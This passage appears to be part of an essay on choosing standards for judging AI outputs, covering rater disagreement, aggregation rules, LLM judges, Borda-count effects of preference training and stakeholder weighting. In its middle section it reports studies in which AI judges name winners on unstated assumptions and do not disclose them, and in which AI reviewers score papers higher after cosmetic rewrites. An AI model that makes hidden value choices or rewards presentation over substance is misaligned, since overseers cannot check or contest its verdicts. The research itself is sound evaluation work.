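
No experiment can run for unlimited time, but researchers can test whether a short discussion brings people closer to agreement. The clearest successes come from tasks with right answers. In *Cicero* (2018), paid online workers argued about disputed items over several turns. Discussion raised individual workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% in a word-association task based on the game Codenames.

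Earlier systems had let workers see an opponent's argument and reconsider once. *Cicero* allowed them to reply to each other, which can expose a misunderstanding that appears only after several exchanges. A single worker who has noticed the right answer can then persuade the others. The wrong traffic count in brief A should be recognised this way once one rater has opened the survey.

A newer set-up for checking AI answers makes the same assumption explicit. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants who have given different answers discuss them over several turns, and then a judge decides. The researchers consider only cases in which at least one of the two answers is correct, and they score the judge on whether she reaches the correct answer. They need a known answer because two consultants can agree on a wrong one, and there is no known answer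 to check against in the case of the buses and the parking bays.

Discussion gives more mixed results where there is no agreed answer. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss texts that they had classified differently, and some of the disputes remained unresolved. Baig and colleagues arranged discussions among AI safety researchers, which revealed both misreadings and substantive disputes.

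*Judgment Sieve* (2023) tries to separate such cases in advance, using one method for ambiguous items and another for items on which people really disagree. For the disagreements, participants explain the criteria they used and then write a guideline together for similar items in future. They aren't asked to settle the item in front of them.

A guideline can make future ratings much more consistent, but that wouldn't show that the raters had come to see the matter the same way. Suppose the council's raters agree to count a parking bay outside a pharmacy as much as two minutes saved on the bus. Their scores will now match because they follow the same rule. Another group could have agreed on five minutes, and its scores would match just as well.

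Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give people more time and better information. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, usually for a weekend, and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator and question experts with competing views. They fill in the same questionnaire before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus. Opinions often shift noticeably, but participants typically still disagree afterwards. Some of the shift may also depend on which briefing materials and experts the organisers choose.

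Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a language model as a mediator. Members of small groups in the UK wrote their opinions on a political question. The model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after the members criticised it. More often than not, people preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

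People can support a shared statement while still disagreeing about the question. The shopkeeper and the bus user might both sign a statement that the high street should be "accessible to everyone" and still prefer different briefs. The statement would score well on a measure of support, but the council would be no closer to knowing which brief to use.

Even a large effect in these studies would be weak evidence about an unlimited process. People who discuss something for an hour mostly exchange facts and arguments that one of them already has, which is why they are good at catching misreadings. They rarely have time to learn a new subject, live differently or change what they care about. Over a year, those changes might lead raters who still disagreed after an hour to agree, or lead raters who had agreed to diverge.

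Participants can also give in for reasons that have little to do with the question, such as politeness, boredom or the confidence of whoever spoke last. And agreement within a group can hide disagreement between groups, because ten people who hear the same speaker first may all adopt that speaker's view.

A better test would give many separate groups the same briefs and documents, with the documents in a different random order for each group. If nearly all the groups reached the same verdict, the order probably didn't matter much, at least for people like the participants over that length of time. If the members of each group agreed with one another but some groups chose brief A and others chose brief B, the groups would have reached consensus without converging on a single verdict. Repeating the test with a day, a week and a month of study would show whether the split shrank with more time.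 Even the longest feasible test would cover only a tiny part of the process the standard describes.

### Agreement on some comparisons

The idealised evaluator may not need to give a single answer to every question. People who can't agree on a voting rule can still all reject one under which everybody loses. Carlsmith allows for similar partial agreement among his possible ideal selves. They might value very different things, but it seems unlikely that many of them would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks.

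In the same way, we can call one output better than another when every reasonable judge, under every reasonable idealisation, would rank it higher. If the judges split, the standard gives no ranking for that pair. These invented marks out of ten show how it would work for a judge who might learn about the high street in either of two orders:

| | Brief A as written | Brief A with the correct traffic count | Brief B |
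|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who started on the bus | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Judge who started in the pharmacy | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Both versions of the judge agree that correcting the count improves brief A, and both rank brief B above brief A as written. They disagree only about whether brief B ranks above the corrected brief A. The council can therefore choose between the two briefs it received, even though the judge has no single view about buses and parking.

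The philosopher Thomas Carson described a similar position in ethics. He argued that if ideal observers would agree about only some moral questions, the ones they would agree about have objectively correct answers and the others may not.

Some of Sobel's critics make the same allowance for a person's own good. In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, one reader compares "well-being" to "bald". A definition of baldness would be worse if it set an exact number of hairs, and a definition of well-being may likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. Another reader imagines that Alice spends a day reading a good book while Bob spends it being beaten up by baboons. It would be strange to conclude from Sobel's argument that nobody can tell whose day was better.

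A sceptic answered that we can also easily see that some computer programs will stop, although Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this for every program. The comparison is a good one and supports both sides. A few obvious cases don't show that the standard will always give an answer, but it can still work in those cases even if it fails in the hard ones.

How often this works depends on which judges and idealisations count as reasonable. Adding another judge or idealisation can remove rankings from the shared list but never add any, because a ranking stays on the list only if all of the verdicts agree on it. If we admitted a judge who had been brainwashed into loving traffic errors, we would lose even the ranking of the corrected brief A above the original. Almost everyone would exclude him, but fewer people would agree about excluding the altruist who has read the egoist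 novel, or a judge who has studied transport for so long that she no longer remembers what it is like to be lost on an unfamiliar street.

It also depends on how good the outputs are. When one brief is full of mistakes and the other is sound, nearly any set of judges will rank them the same way. As AI systems make fewer plain mistakes, more of the comparisons people care about will probably resemble the one between brief B and the corrected brief A, where the judge's answer depends on whether she started on the bus or in the pharmacy.

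## Why can data and statistics not choose the standard?

If one judge's answer can depend on whether she started on the bus or in the pharmacy, the council could give up on ideal judges and rely on the ratings of five thousand people instead of five. That would remove some of its doubts, but mostly it would give a very precise measurement of whatever the council's procedure measures, which may not be what the council wanted to know.

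### What more ratings can fix

The error in an average rating has two parts:

estimate − target = (estimate − *m*) + (*m* − target)

Here *m* is the average rating the council would get if it put the same question to everyone it might have asked, under the same conditions. The first part is sampling error, which halves each time the number of raters quadruples. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the average of 25 raters will typically differ from *m* by about 0.4 points, and the average of 2,500 raters by about 0.04.

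The second part stays the same size however many people the council asks. Raters with twenty minutes might overlook the wrong traffic count and give brief A an average of 7, when the same people would give it 5 after opening the survey. The average of 2,500 hurried raters will be very close to 7, and its tiny margin of error will not include the two-point gap.

Rating more items doesn't help either. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) describe a case much like the following in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. People label a hundred items and get ten wrong. A program that labels every item correctly agrees with them on 90. A second program repeats their ten mistakes and makes ten more of its own, so it also agrees with them on 90, though it is right about only 80. With a million items in the same proportions, the two programs would still agree with people equally often.

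To tell the programs apart, somebody has to find the true answers to at least some items, as the specialists did when they rechecked their physics solutions. Better data can solve this problem because everyone already agrees that the target is the true answer. Statistical methods can also use a few trusted answers to correct an LLM judge's scores, but somebody has to decide which answers to trust.

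### A hundred verdicts without any noise

Now suppose the council has no measurement problem. A hundred people have studied the two briefs for as long as they liked, with every relevant fact, and none will ever change their mind. Sixty give brief A 7 out of 10 and forty give it 1. All of them give brief B 5.

| Rule | Brief A | Brief B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4.6 | 5 | B |
| Median score | 7 | 5 | A |
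| Number of people who prefer it | 60 | 40 | A |
| Score from the least satisfied group | 1 | 5 | B |

Every figure in the table is exact. If the council asked 100,000 people and found the same split, the table would be the same apart from larger numbers in the third row. The rules give different results because they measure different things. The mean measures average satisfaction, the count of preferences shows which brief would win a vote, and the last row shows how the people who like each brief least rate it.

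Knowing the size of the split would still help. If *p* is the share of people who give brief A a 7, its mean score is 7*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 6*p*, which is above 5 only when *p* is more than two-thirds. Brief A wins a vote when *p* is more than one half, and it satisfies the least satisfied group better than brief B only when *p* is 1. So if 80% of people liked brief A, the mean, the median and the vote would all favour it. At 60%, the vote would favour brief A but the mean would not, so the council would still have to choose between average satisfaction and a majority, however precisely it measured *p*.

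The mean also depends on how people use the scale. Suppose the sixty supporters of brief A start scoring a little more generously and write 8 where they used to write 7. They feel the same about the brief and rank the two briefs in the same order, so the vote doesn't change, but brief A's mean rises to 5.2 and is now higher than brief B's. Before the council can rely on the mean, it has to decide that a point from one person counts the same as a point from another, and that the step from 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 6 to 7.

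Evidence can settle the choice between a mean and a median when both are estimates of the same quantity. If forty people measure the length of a table and a few misread the tape, the median will probably be closer to the true length, and a study of how people misread tapes could confirm it. But the hundred raters are not misreading anything, and nobody thinks brief A deserves 4.6. The usual advice to discount extreme values would be harmful here, because the forty 1s might come from the people who could no longer reach the pharmacy.

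Letting the hundred people vote on the rule would still leave the council with a rule to choose. The sixty who like brief A have a reason to vote for majority rule, and the other forty have a reason to vote for a rule that protects whoever would lose most. If they voted that way, majority rule would get 60 votes to 40, but it would win only if the council had already decided to count the vote by majority.

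This argument holds whether or not values are a matter of opinion. Someone who believes that one of the four rules is objectively the fair one would see the same table as everyone else, and would have to defend her rule with a moral argument.

### Merging the raters into one label

Evaluators make a similar choice when they merge several ratings into a gold label, though they often treat this as a routine way to reduce noise. Resnick and colleagues show how this choice can change a score. In their example, 60% of people think a certain kind of comment breaks a website's rules, and a program always flags such comments. The program's verdict matches that of one randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It matches the majority verdict of three people about 65% of the time, of five people about 68%, and of 101 people about 98%, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

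Whether 60% or 100% is the right score depends on what the disagreement means. If people can legitimately differ about the comments, the program satisfies 60% of people, and a bigger panel gives a worse estimate of that figure. But if the comments break the rules and 40% of people have failed to notice, the program is always right. The ratings are the same in both cases. Resnick and colleagues think the answer is obvious for some tasks, since a tumour is either there or not and a joke is only as funny as people find it. For content moderation, they say a reasonable analyst could take either view.

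They add that an evaluator must also settle whether what they call equanimity holds, meaning that a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or borderline. A missed tumour harms the patient just as much if it was hard to see as if it was easy to see. The hospital may care more about the easy one, since missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught is more likely to end in a lawsuit. Nobody could tell from the scans whether to grade the program from the patient's position or the hospital's.

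These choices can change which of two programs looks better. Suppose four out of ten comments would each offend 90% of people, and the other six would each offend 45%. A program that flags everything agrees with a randomly chosen person 63% of the time, and a program that flags nothing agrees 37% of the time. But a very large panel, deciding by majority vote, would flag only the four comments that offend 90% of people. Against that panel's verdicts, flagging everything scores 40% and flagging nothing scores 60%.

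Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a program against each rater separately and averaging the scores when the task is subjective or when obvious mistakes matter more than borderline ones. If there is an objective answer and all mistakes are equally bad, an evaluator should use the true answers. If she can't get them, no panel of any fixed size is guaranteed to give the right score, though the researchers think such cases are uncommon.

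This is good advice for many purposes, and they prove that checking against one randomly chosen rater gives the right score on average for a subjective task. But the proof assumes a definition of the right score. They follow Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principle and define a program's value as its average benefit to the population. Someone who cared most about the users the program serves worst could accept every step of the proof and still reject that definition.

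### The people who mark and the people who compete

A score of 63% is hard to interpret on its own, so a manager may want to know how many human raters it takes to match the program. Resnick and colleagues call this number the program's rater equivalence. To calculate it, they divide the raters into two panels. The benchmark panel labels the same items as the program, and a rule combines its members' labels into one answer. The evaluation panel supplies the labels used to score both the program and the benchmark panel. The rater equivalence is the size of the smallest benchmark panel that does at least as well as the program.

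The number of raters need not be whole. In one illustration it is 1.96, which means using two raters for 96% of the items and one for the rest. A poor method of combining the benchmark panel's labels weakens the human panel and makes the program look better than it is.

Adding people to the benchmark panel makes it harder for a program to match, at least if the method of combining their judgments is good, but it doesn't show who should be on the evaluation panel. In one of the paper's examples, the benchmark panel consists of students grading one another's work and the evaluation panel is a single professor. A program might be worth six students when the professor's grades are the standard. If the department decided that the course was meant to teach students to write for the public, it might replace the professor with newspaper readers, and the same program might then be worth only two students.

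An AI that picks the better of two briefs on the high street could match the transport engineers' choices as well as five clerks do, but match the bus passengers' choices no better than one clerk does. Both figures would be useful to a council that knew whose choices it wanted the AI to match. Resnick and colleagues say the raters should represent the population of interest. Survey methods can help with that once somebody has named the population.

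### When two answers are both reasonable

So far each rater has had one definite answer. Under rating indeterminacy, she may have several but must still pick one on the form. Guerdan and colleagues call all her stable answers together her stable response set. For a yes-or-no question, the set could be "Yes" alone, "No" alone, or both.

Two things happen between that set and the tick on the form. The rater may lose concentration and overlook an option she would normally accept, or accept one she would normally reject. If she still has two options left, she then has to choose between them. The researchers write this as

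*O* = *F*(*E* *θ*\*)

where *θ*\* is the share of raters who hold each stable response set, *E* describes their lapses, *F* describes how they choose when they have to pick one option, and *O* is the share of ticks that each option gets. Their target is *θ*\*, but the usual evaluation records only *O*.

The difficulty is working backwards. These invented figures show two groups of a hundred careful raters answering the question "Is this brief misleading?"

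| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Yes" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Only "No" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| Tick "Yes" when they must pick one | 40 | 40 |
| Tick "No" when they must pick one | 60 | 60 |

In the second group, half of the people who accept both answers tick "Yes" and half tick "No". The two groups' forms look the same, but 40% of the first group would accept the verdict that the brief is misleading, compared with 80% of the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the task lets raters express every view they might hold, infinitely many patterns of response sets are consistent with the same ticks. Collecting more forms would not help the council tell which group it had asked.

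A different form would solve this problem. The council could ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or add a clearly defined "Maybe" box. If it already had thousands of ordinary forms, it could collect both kinds of answer on a small sample and use them to estimate *F*. In the researchers' experiments, about a hundred of these paired answers worked almost as well as knowing *F* exactly.

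Then somebody has to decide what to do with the answers. Suppose the council will send back any brief that enough people could reasonably call misleading. It would send back the brief that the second group rated if the cut-off were 50%, but keep it if the cut-off were 90%. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off "a policy determination". Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, uses a 50% cut-off for toxicity. A children's website might use 10% without making a statistical mistake.

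The form in which people give their ratings matters a good deal when developers choose an LLM judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final version of this work, tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. The standard method, which picks the model that best matches people's forced choices, sometimes picked a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one picked using response sets.

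Models and people differ in how they choose when more than one answer seems reasonable. For example, researchers estimated how often a judge that rated a summary's fluency unfavourably would also have accepted the favourable rating. The figure ranged from 10% for one model to 53% for another. A model can therefore give a different answer from people even when it agrees with them about which answers are reasonable, and it can also give the same answer when it disagrees with them about that.

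The 31% figure is the largest gap, not a typical one. The existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to test a range of assumptions about which other answers those people would have accepted. "Worse" means worse at reproducing decisions based on people's response sets, so a company that wanted to predict which box its customers would tick might be right to choose the other judge. The researchers justify their target by arguing that a forced choice discards part of what raters think. That is a good argument, but it is about what evaluators should want to know.

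### Trade-offs that the rubric leaves out

A single rater who scores every criterion perfectly can still lack a standard for deciding which answer is better overall. In the travel example from Pan and colleagues, answer A gives two ways to travel, with the cost, while answer B gives one option in few words. Each passes the two criteria that the other fails, so checking the answers further would not settle which is better.

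Let *s* be the combined weight of the two criteria that answer A passes, with all four weights adding up to 1. Answer A's lead over answer B is

*s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1

The two weightings in the example set *s* at 0.70 and 0.30. The rubric allows any value from 0.30 to 0.70, so answer A's lead could be anywhere from −0.40 to +0.40.

Pan and colleagues propose naming a winner only when the whole interval is on one side of zero, meaning that every permitted weighting favours the same answer. The travel rubric fails this test. If its owner added a requirement that answer A's two criteria together count for at least 0.55, the interval would run from +0.10 to +0.40 and answer A would win. That would be a good way to reach a verdict, provided the owner stated that requirement. Giving equal weight to all four criteria is also a choice, and here it produces a tie.

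They call picking a winner without declaring the extra assumption "silent value completion". It can be hard to notice because a judge that does it may still agree with the human raters, who may have made the same assumption.

The six models that Pan and colleagues ran without reasoning often named a winner in conflicts where their instructions forbade it. The format did not cause these errors, since all six models answered correctly in all 2,566 cases where one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on some, and in all 289 cases where the two responses were equal.

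The researchers then swapped the labels of the two responses to find the choices that didn't depend on which response came first. In all 577 of these, the models chose the response that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had specifically forbidden deciding by majority. The models had in effect added a rule that all the criteria counted equally.

Reasoning almost eliminated this fault, but models still supplied their own trade-off when the prompt didn't say how to handle conflicts. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. When the prompt included the explicit rule, the model never named an unsupported winner in the 400 cases. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 cases. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of all 400, it didn't state the assumption it had used. The required answer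 format also changed with the instruction, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

Whether an unstated assumption does harm depends on who would have objected to it. A student who wants to reach the campus won't care. But if a council used such a judge to compare thousands of planning briefs, the judge's unstated assumption about parking and buses would affect every result, and a councillor who disagreed would have nothing in writing to object to.

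Even when people agree on a rule and apply it correctly, it may not give the verdict someone wanted. Pan and colleagues tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also give an overall preference. They predicted that a person would prefer one answer only when it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Using that person's own scores, they predicted the opposite of the person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). Using the average scores of the other three people, they did so in 780 (28.8%).

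A single other person's scores did about as badly as the average, so averaging was not the cause. People had scored the criteria differently. Three colleagues are a poor substitute for this rater if the target is her own preference. But if the target is what the group prefers, the average of her colleagues' scores may be better evidence than her own, and some of the 780 "errors" may be the more useful judgments.

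### How far facts can narrow the choice

One could reply that people choose a standard in light of their other beliefs and aims, and that evidence can show the standard doesn't fit those beliefs and aims.

Evidence can show that a person's standard is inconsistent. If a rater prefers a more helpful answer to a more truthful one, and nothing else separates them, she must give helpfulness a larger weight. If she later makes the opposite choice between two answers with the same pattern of scores, no fixed weighting can explain both choices. Pan and colleagues used earlier choices by 80 MultiPref raters to work out which weightings were possible for each rater. With up to four choices per rater, no weighting fitted two of the raters. With up to eight, that number rose to four.

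A rater who learns this about herself has good reason to reconsider her choices. But she may not have made a mistake, since she might be using a rule that no set of weights can represent, such as never accepting a harmful answer however helpful it is. If she did contradict herself, she can't keep both choices as they stand, but the record doesn't settle which one to give up.

The raters' past choices also predicted their later ones only fairly well. The weightings that fitted the earlier choices produced 106 new verdicts that the researchers could check against a clear preference, and 16 were wrong. Even a perfect record of how someone has traded truthfulness for helpfulness would not show whether she was right to make those trades.

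Evidence can also show what would happen if people adopted a standard. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 conference papers without adding any experiments, then submitted both versions to AI reviewers. The rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. This is a strong reason not to define a good paper by AI reviewers' scores, because nearly everyone involved already wants peer review to reward better science rather than better presentation.

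The same study also includes a case where that kind of agreement is missing. AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 and with human scores at only 0.15. These correlations can't show which group is biased because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth for the quality of a paper. They also found that human reviewers' scores predicted which papers the conference accepted better than AI reviewers' scores did, which is a reason to trust the human scores if acceptance is the right standard. Someone could propose later citations as the standard instead, and an earlier study that Baumann and colleagues cite found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers.

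Baumann and colleagues want large surveys of what authors, reviewers, organisers and the public value in peer review. Such surveys could correct a lot of guesswork. For example, organisers might learn that authors would gladly wait another month for a more careful review. But authors may want detailed comments while reviewers want to spend less time reviewing, and the researchers call weighing such goals "a normative question, not a technical one".

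Sometimes the evidence is good enough to estimate how many comparisons a standard would leave undecided and how often it would contradict people's preferences. Pan and colleagues used HUMAINE, a set of comparisons in which people judged AI systems on task performance, communication style, conversational flow, and trust and safety, and then named an overall winner. The researchers tested a rule that named a winner only if one system was at least as good on all four criteria and better on at least one. The rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Where people had a clear preference, its verdict contradicted that preference 0.9% of the time.

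They then declared that each criterion should count for between 20% and 40% of the total. This settled another 756 comparisons, in which one system won on three criteria and lost on the fourth. These extra verdicts contradicted people's clear preferences 3.9% of the time. A more cautious version, which let safety count for up to 55%, left 238 of the 756 undecided because the system that won on three criteria had lost on safety.

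People had a clear preference in 225 of those 238 comparisons. By leaving them undecided, the cautious version avoids 14 verdicts that people would have disagreed with and gives up 211 that they would have agreed with. A company that makes a quiz game might reject this trade-off, while one that makes a medical assistant might readily accept it. Both could use the same figures and still disagree about how bad it is to prefer the less safe system by mistake, which none of the 30,425 comparisons measures.

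## Who sets the weights when stakeholders' values conflict?

The makers of a quiz game and a medical assistant can weight safety differently because each chooses for its own product. But the council has to choose one plan for a street everybody shares, so its weights will bind people who would have chosen different ones.

### Three groups, two briefs

Suppose someone has corrected the traffic count in brief A, and everyone in town has studied both briefs for as long as they liked. This has changed some minds. Shopkeepers who thought their customers came by car used to prefer brief B. They have since learned that most customers arrive on foot or by bus, and as a group they now prefer brief A. Disabled residents who need to park near the pharmacy still prefer brief B. The considered scores out of ten are:

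| | Brief A | Brief B |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | 8 | 4 |
| Bus users | 6 | 5 |
| Disabled residents | 2 | 7 |

To get one score per brief, the council multiplies each group's score by a weight and adds up the results. Three sets of weights give three outcomes:

| Weights for shopkeepers, bus users, disabled residents | Brief A | Brief B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (one third each) | 5.3 | 5.3 | Tie |
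| By headcount (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 6.0 | 5.0 | A |
| By what is at stake (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 4.4 | 5.8 | B |

If the shopkeepers' weight stays at 0.2, brief A wins whenever the disabled residents' weight is below about 0.27. Weighting by headcount gives the disabled residents 0.1. The last row gives them 0.5, based on the view that losing access to a pharmacy is much worse than sitting on a slower bus.

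Even with equal weights and no change in anyone's opinion, the result depends on how the council draws the groups. If it splits bus users into commuters and students, who both give the same scores, there are four groups and brief A wins by 5.5 to 5.25. If it instead splits disabled residents into wheelchair users and people who can't walk far, brief B wins by 5.75 to 4.5.

More study corrected the shopkeepers' mistake about their customers, but it won't necessarily end the conflict. The other two groups aren't mistaken, and more study may only make them surer of what they stand to lose.

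The council could instead ask a single ideal evaluator to weigh the groups, but she would still have to choose whether to weight by headcount or by stakes. Even the impartiality of Firth's ideal observer wouldn't settle that choice, because neither method favours anyone by name. Before she can produce a total, she needs a view on whether it is fair for small benefits to many people to outweigh a large loss to a few. Whoever specifies her must either give her that view or accept whichever one she has.

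### Whose values, measured how, combined how

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that an AI can't simply follow society's views, because society has no single combined view. The AI's designers first have to decide whose values count, which Baum calls standing, and then how to measure and aggregate those values. In the notation for the idealised evaluator, standing is the choice of *R*, measurement covers *I* and *q*, and aggregation is *A*.

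Baum's example of standing is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. The passengers may like to go fast, but everyone else breathes the extra pollution and has no say. Children are another hard case, because about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and elections usually exclude them. On the high street, the council would also have to decide whether to count people who are healthy today but will need a parking bay in twenty years.

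People's values are hard to measure because people don't have one consistent set. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her opinion of how people ought to drive would save energy, and either could be said to reflect her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The estimates ranged from people valuing future benefits more than present ones to people giving them no value at all, and much of the variation seems to come from the researchers' methods.

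Anyone who idealises people must also choose how those people should reflect, and Baum doubts that reflection always improves their values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's earlier, common-sense views were probably better. Someone who accepts Benatar's argument would reply that reflection corrected those views. Both are judging the idealisation by values they already hold.

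Some values are hard to combine even when everyone agrees on the measurements. One person may refuse to accept heavy pollution whatever the benefits, and another may refuse any limit on driving. If the AI gives both refusals infinite weight, it can't add them up, but if it caps the weights, it misrepresents both people.

Baum rejects the suggestion that designers could leave these decisions to the AI. A group can vote on who should have a vote, but someone has to decide who takes part in that vote. In the United States, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Likewise, a council that asks an AI to find fair weights must still tell it whose ideas of fairness to consult. People may also try to rig the answer. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* describes possible methods, including changing who is in the society through fertility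 policy or even genocide.

### Comparing one person's 8 with another's

Weighted averages assume that a point from a bus user means the same as a point from a disabled resident. The bus users' scores for the two briefs differ by one point, and the disabled residents' scores differ by five. Perhaps the disabled residents have five times as much at stake, or perhaps the bus users rarely give anything above a 6.

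Which weights make sense depends on whether the groups' scores share a common scale, and nobody can tell that from the scores alone. If the scores already reflect how much each group stands to gain or lose, giving disabled residents extra weight because they have more at stake counts those stakes twice. If each group has instead stretched its scale to fit its own preferences, the extra weight corrects for that.

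A common remedy is to rescale each group's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. With only two briefs, this removes all information about how strong each preference is. Every group ends up with +1 for the brief it prefers and −1 for the other, so the bus users' mild preference counts as much as the disabled residents' strong one. With equal weights, brief A now wins by two groups to one.

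The same remedy, equalising the variance of everyone's scores, gives extreme people extra power when there are many options. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes Bob, who gives the top score to one option and the lowest possible score to everything else. Suppose there are 10,000 possible street layouts, and Bob scores one of them 1 and the rest 0. His scores have very little variance, so rescaling them to a variance of 1 puts his favourite about 100 points ahead of every other layout. For a neighbour who scores half the layouts 1 and half 0, the same rescaling produces a gap of only 2 points. Bob can therefore outvote about 50 such neighbours, even if they all dislike his favourite layout.

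In general, Bob's advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of options. This hardly matters to a council with two briefs, but under a proposal like Yudkowsky's, in which a powerful AI would choose among an immense number of possible futures, Bob could outvote billions of people.

Other rules have different weaknesses. If the AI must choose any option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, a group of 51% that agrees on everything can do what it likes to the other 49%, even if it cares very little about the outcome. Alternatively, people's representatives could bargain, knowing that if they fail to agree, the AI will carry out the wishes of one person chosen at random. This gives small groups some leverage, but whoever threatens the greatest harm gets the most, because the others will concede the most to avoid it.

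### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who train models on human feedback usually ask people which of two answers is better, so they may never write down any weights, but their method still combines people's preferences in a particular way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference training ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

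Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. A reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). It predicts that people will prefer *y* to *z* with probability *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *σ* is a function that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted success against the alternatives matches its actual success:

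Borda(*y*) = average over *z* of *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

The right-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore get a higher reward.

The proof assumes that the developer knows how often people prefer each answer to every other, and that the reward model can score each answer independently of the others. Real training uses far fewer comparisons and a single model for all questions, so it only approximates a Borda count. The result also concerns the reward model's ranking, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) extends it to the finished system only when training omits regularisation, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the penalty, how often the system gives an answer also depends on how likely the original model was to give it.

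Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. According to *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026), DPO also puts answers in Borda order if every rater ranks all of them and the original model was equally likely to give each one. Without those conditions, the order can differ.

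A third brief, C, shows what the rule favours. It closes the street to cars all day except for people with disabled parking permits. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank the briefs A, C, B, and the other 40 rank them C, B, A.

| | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 2 |
| Brief B | 40% over A, 0% over C | 20% | 0 |
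| Brief C | 40% over A, 100% over B | 70% | 1 |

Brief C wins the Borda count, although most people prefer brief A. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrower majority likes best. That may be what a divided town needs, but critics complain that it rewards blandness.

Small decisions about the data can change the winner. Before training, many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Training on those labels ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, so brief A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that training also follows pairwise majorities when only one person judges each comparison. The choice of alternatives matters too. If nobody had included brief B, brief A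 would have beaten brief C by 60 to 40. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this is a practical worry for them.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 supporters of brief A falsely ranked brief C last, brief C's Borda score would fall from 70% to 40% and brief A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

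With only two briefs, a Borda count is a majority vote. If the raters are representative of the town's population, 90% prefer brief A, and it wins whether the disabled residents would score it 6 or 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot with mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The majority gets slightly more useful answers, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

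### When no weighting is right

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that for some choices there are no correct weights, so the council may have none to find. Two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either.

Her argument relies on small improvements. Suppose the councillors have thought hard about the briefs and can't say that either is better. Someone then improves brief A slightly, so that buses run ten seconds faster. If the briefs had been exactly equal, the improved brief A would be better than brief B. Yet the councillors may reasonably find the choice just as hard, which suggests the briefs were never equal.

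A weighted total can't represent this. With equal weights the briefs tie, but raising the bus users' score for brief A from 6 to 6.1 would break the tie. Any other fixed weights produce either a winner or a tie that the slightest improvement would break.

Some philosophers reply that one brief may be better without anyone being able to tell, or that "better" is too vague to settle close cases. But if Chang is right and the briefs are on a par, the councillors won't find the answer by thinking longer. They can still commit themselves to one plan, for example by deciding to be a town that puts access first. An ideal evaluator could tell them that the briefs were on a par, but she couldn't make that commitment for them.

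### What gives someone the right to decide?

Legal scholars have met a similar problem in debating whether people have a right to a human judge rather than a machine. Some argue that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this "cold comfort" when nobody is sure which decision is better.

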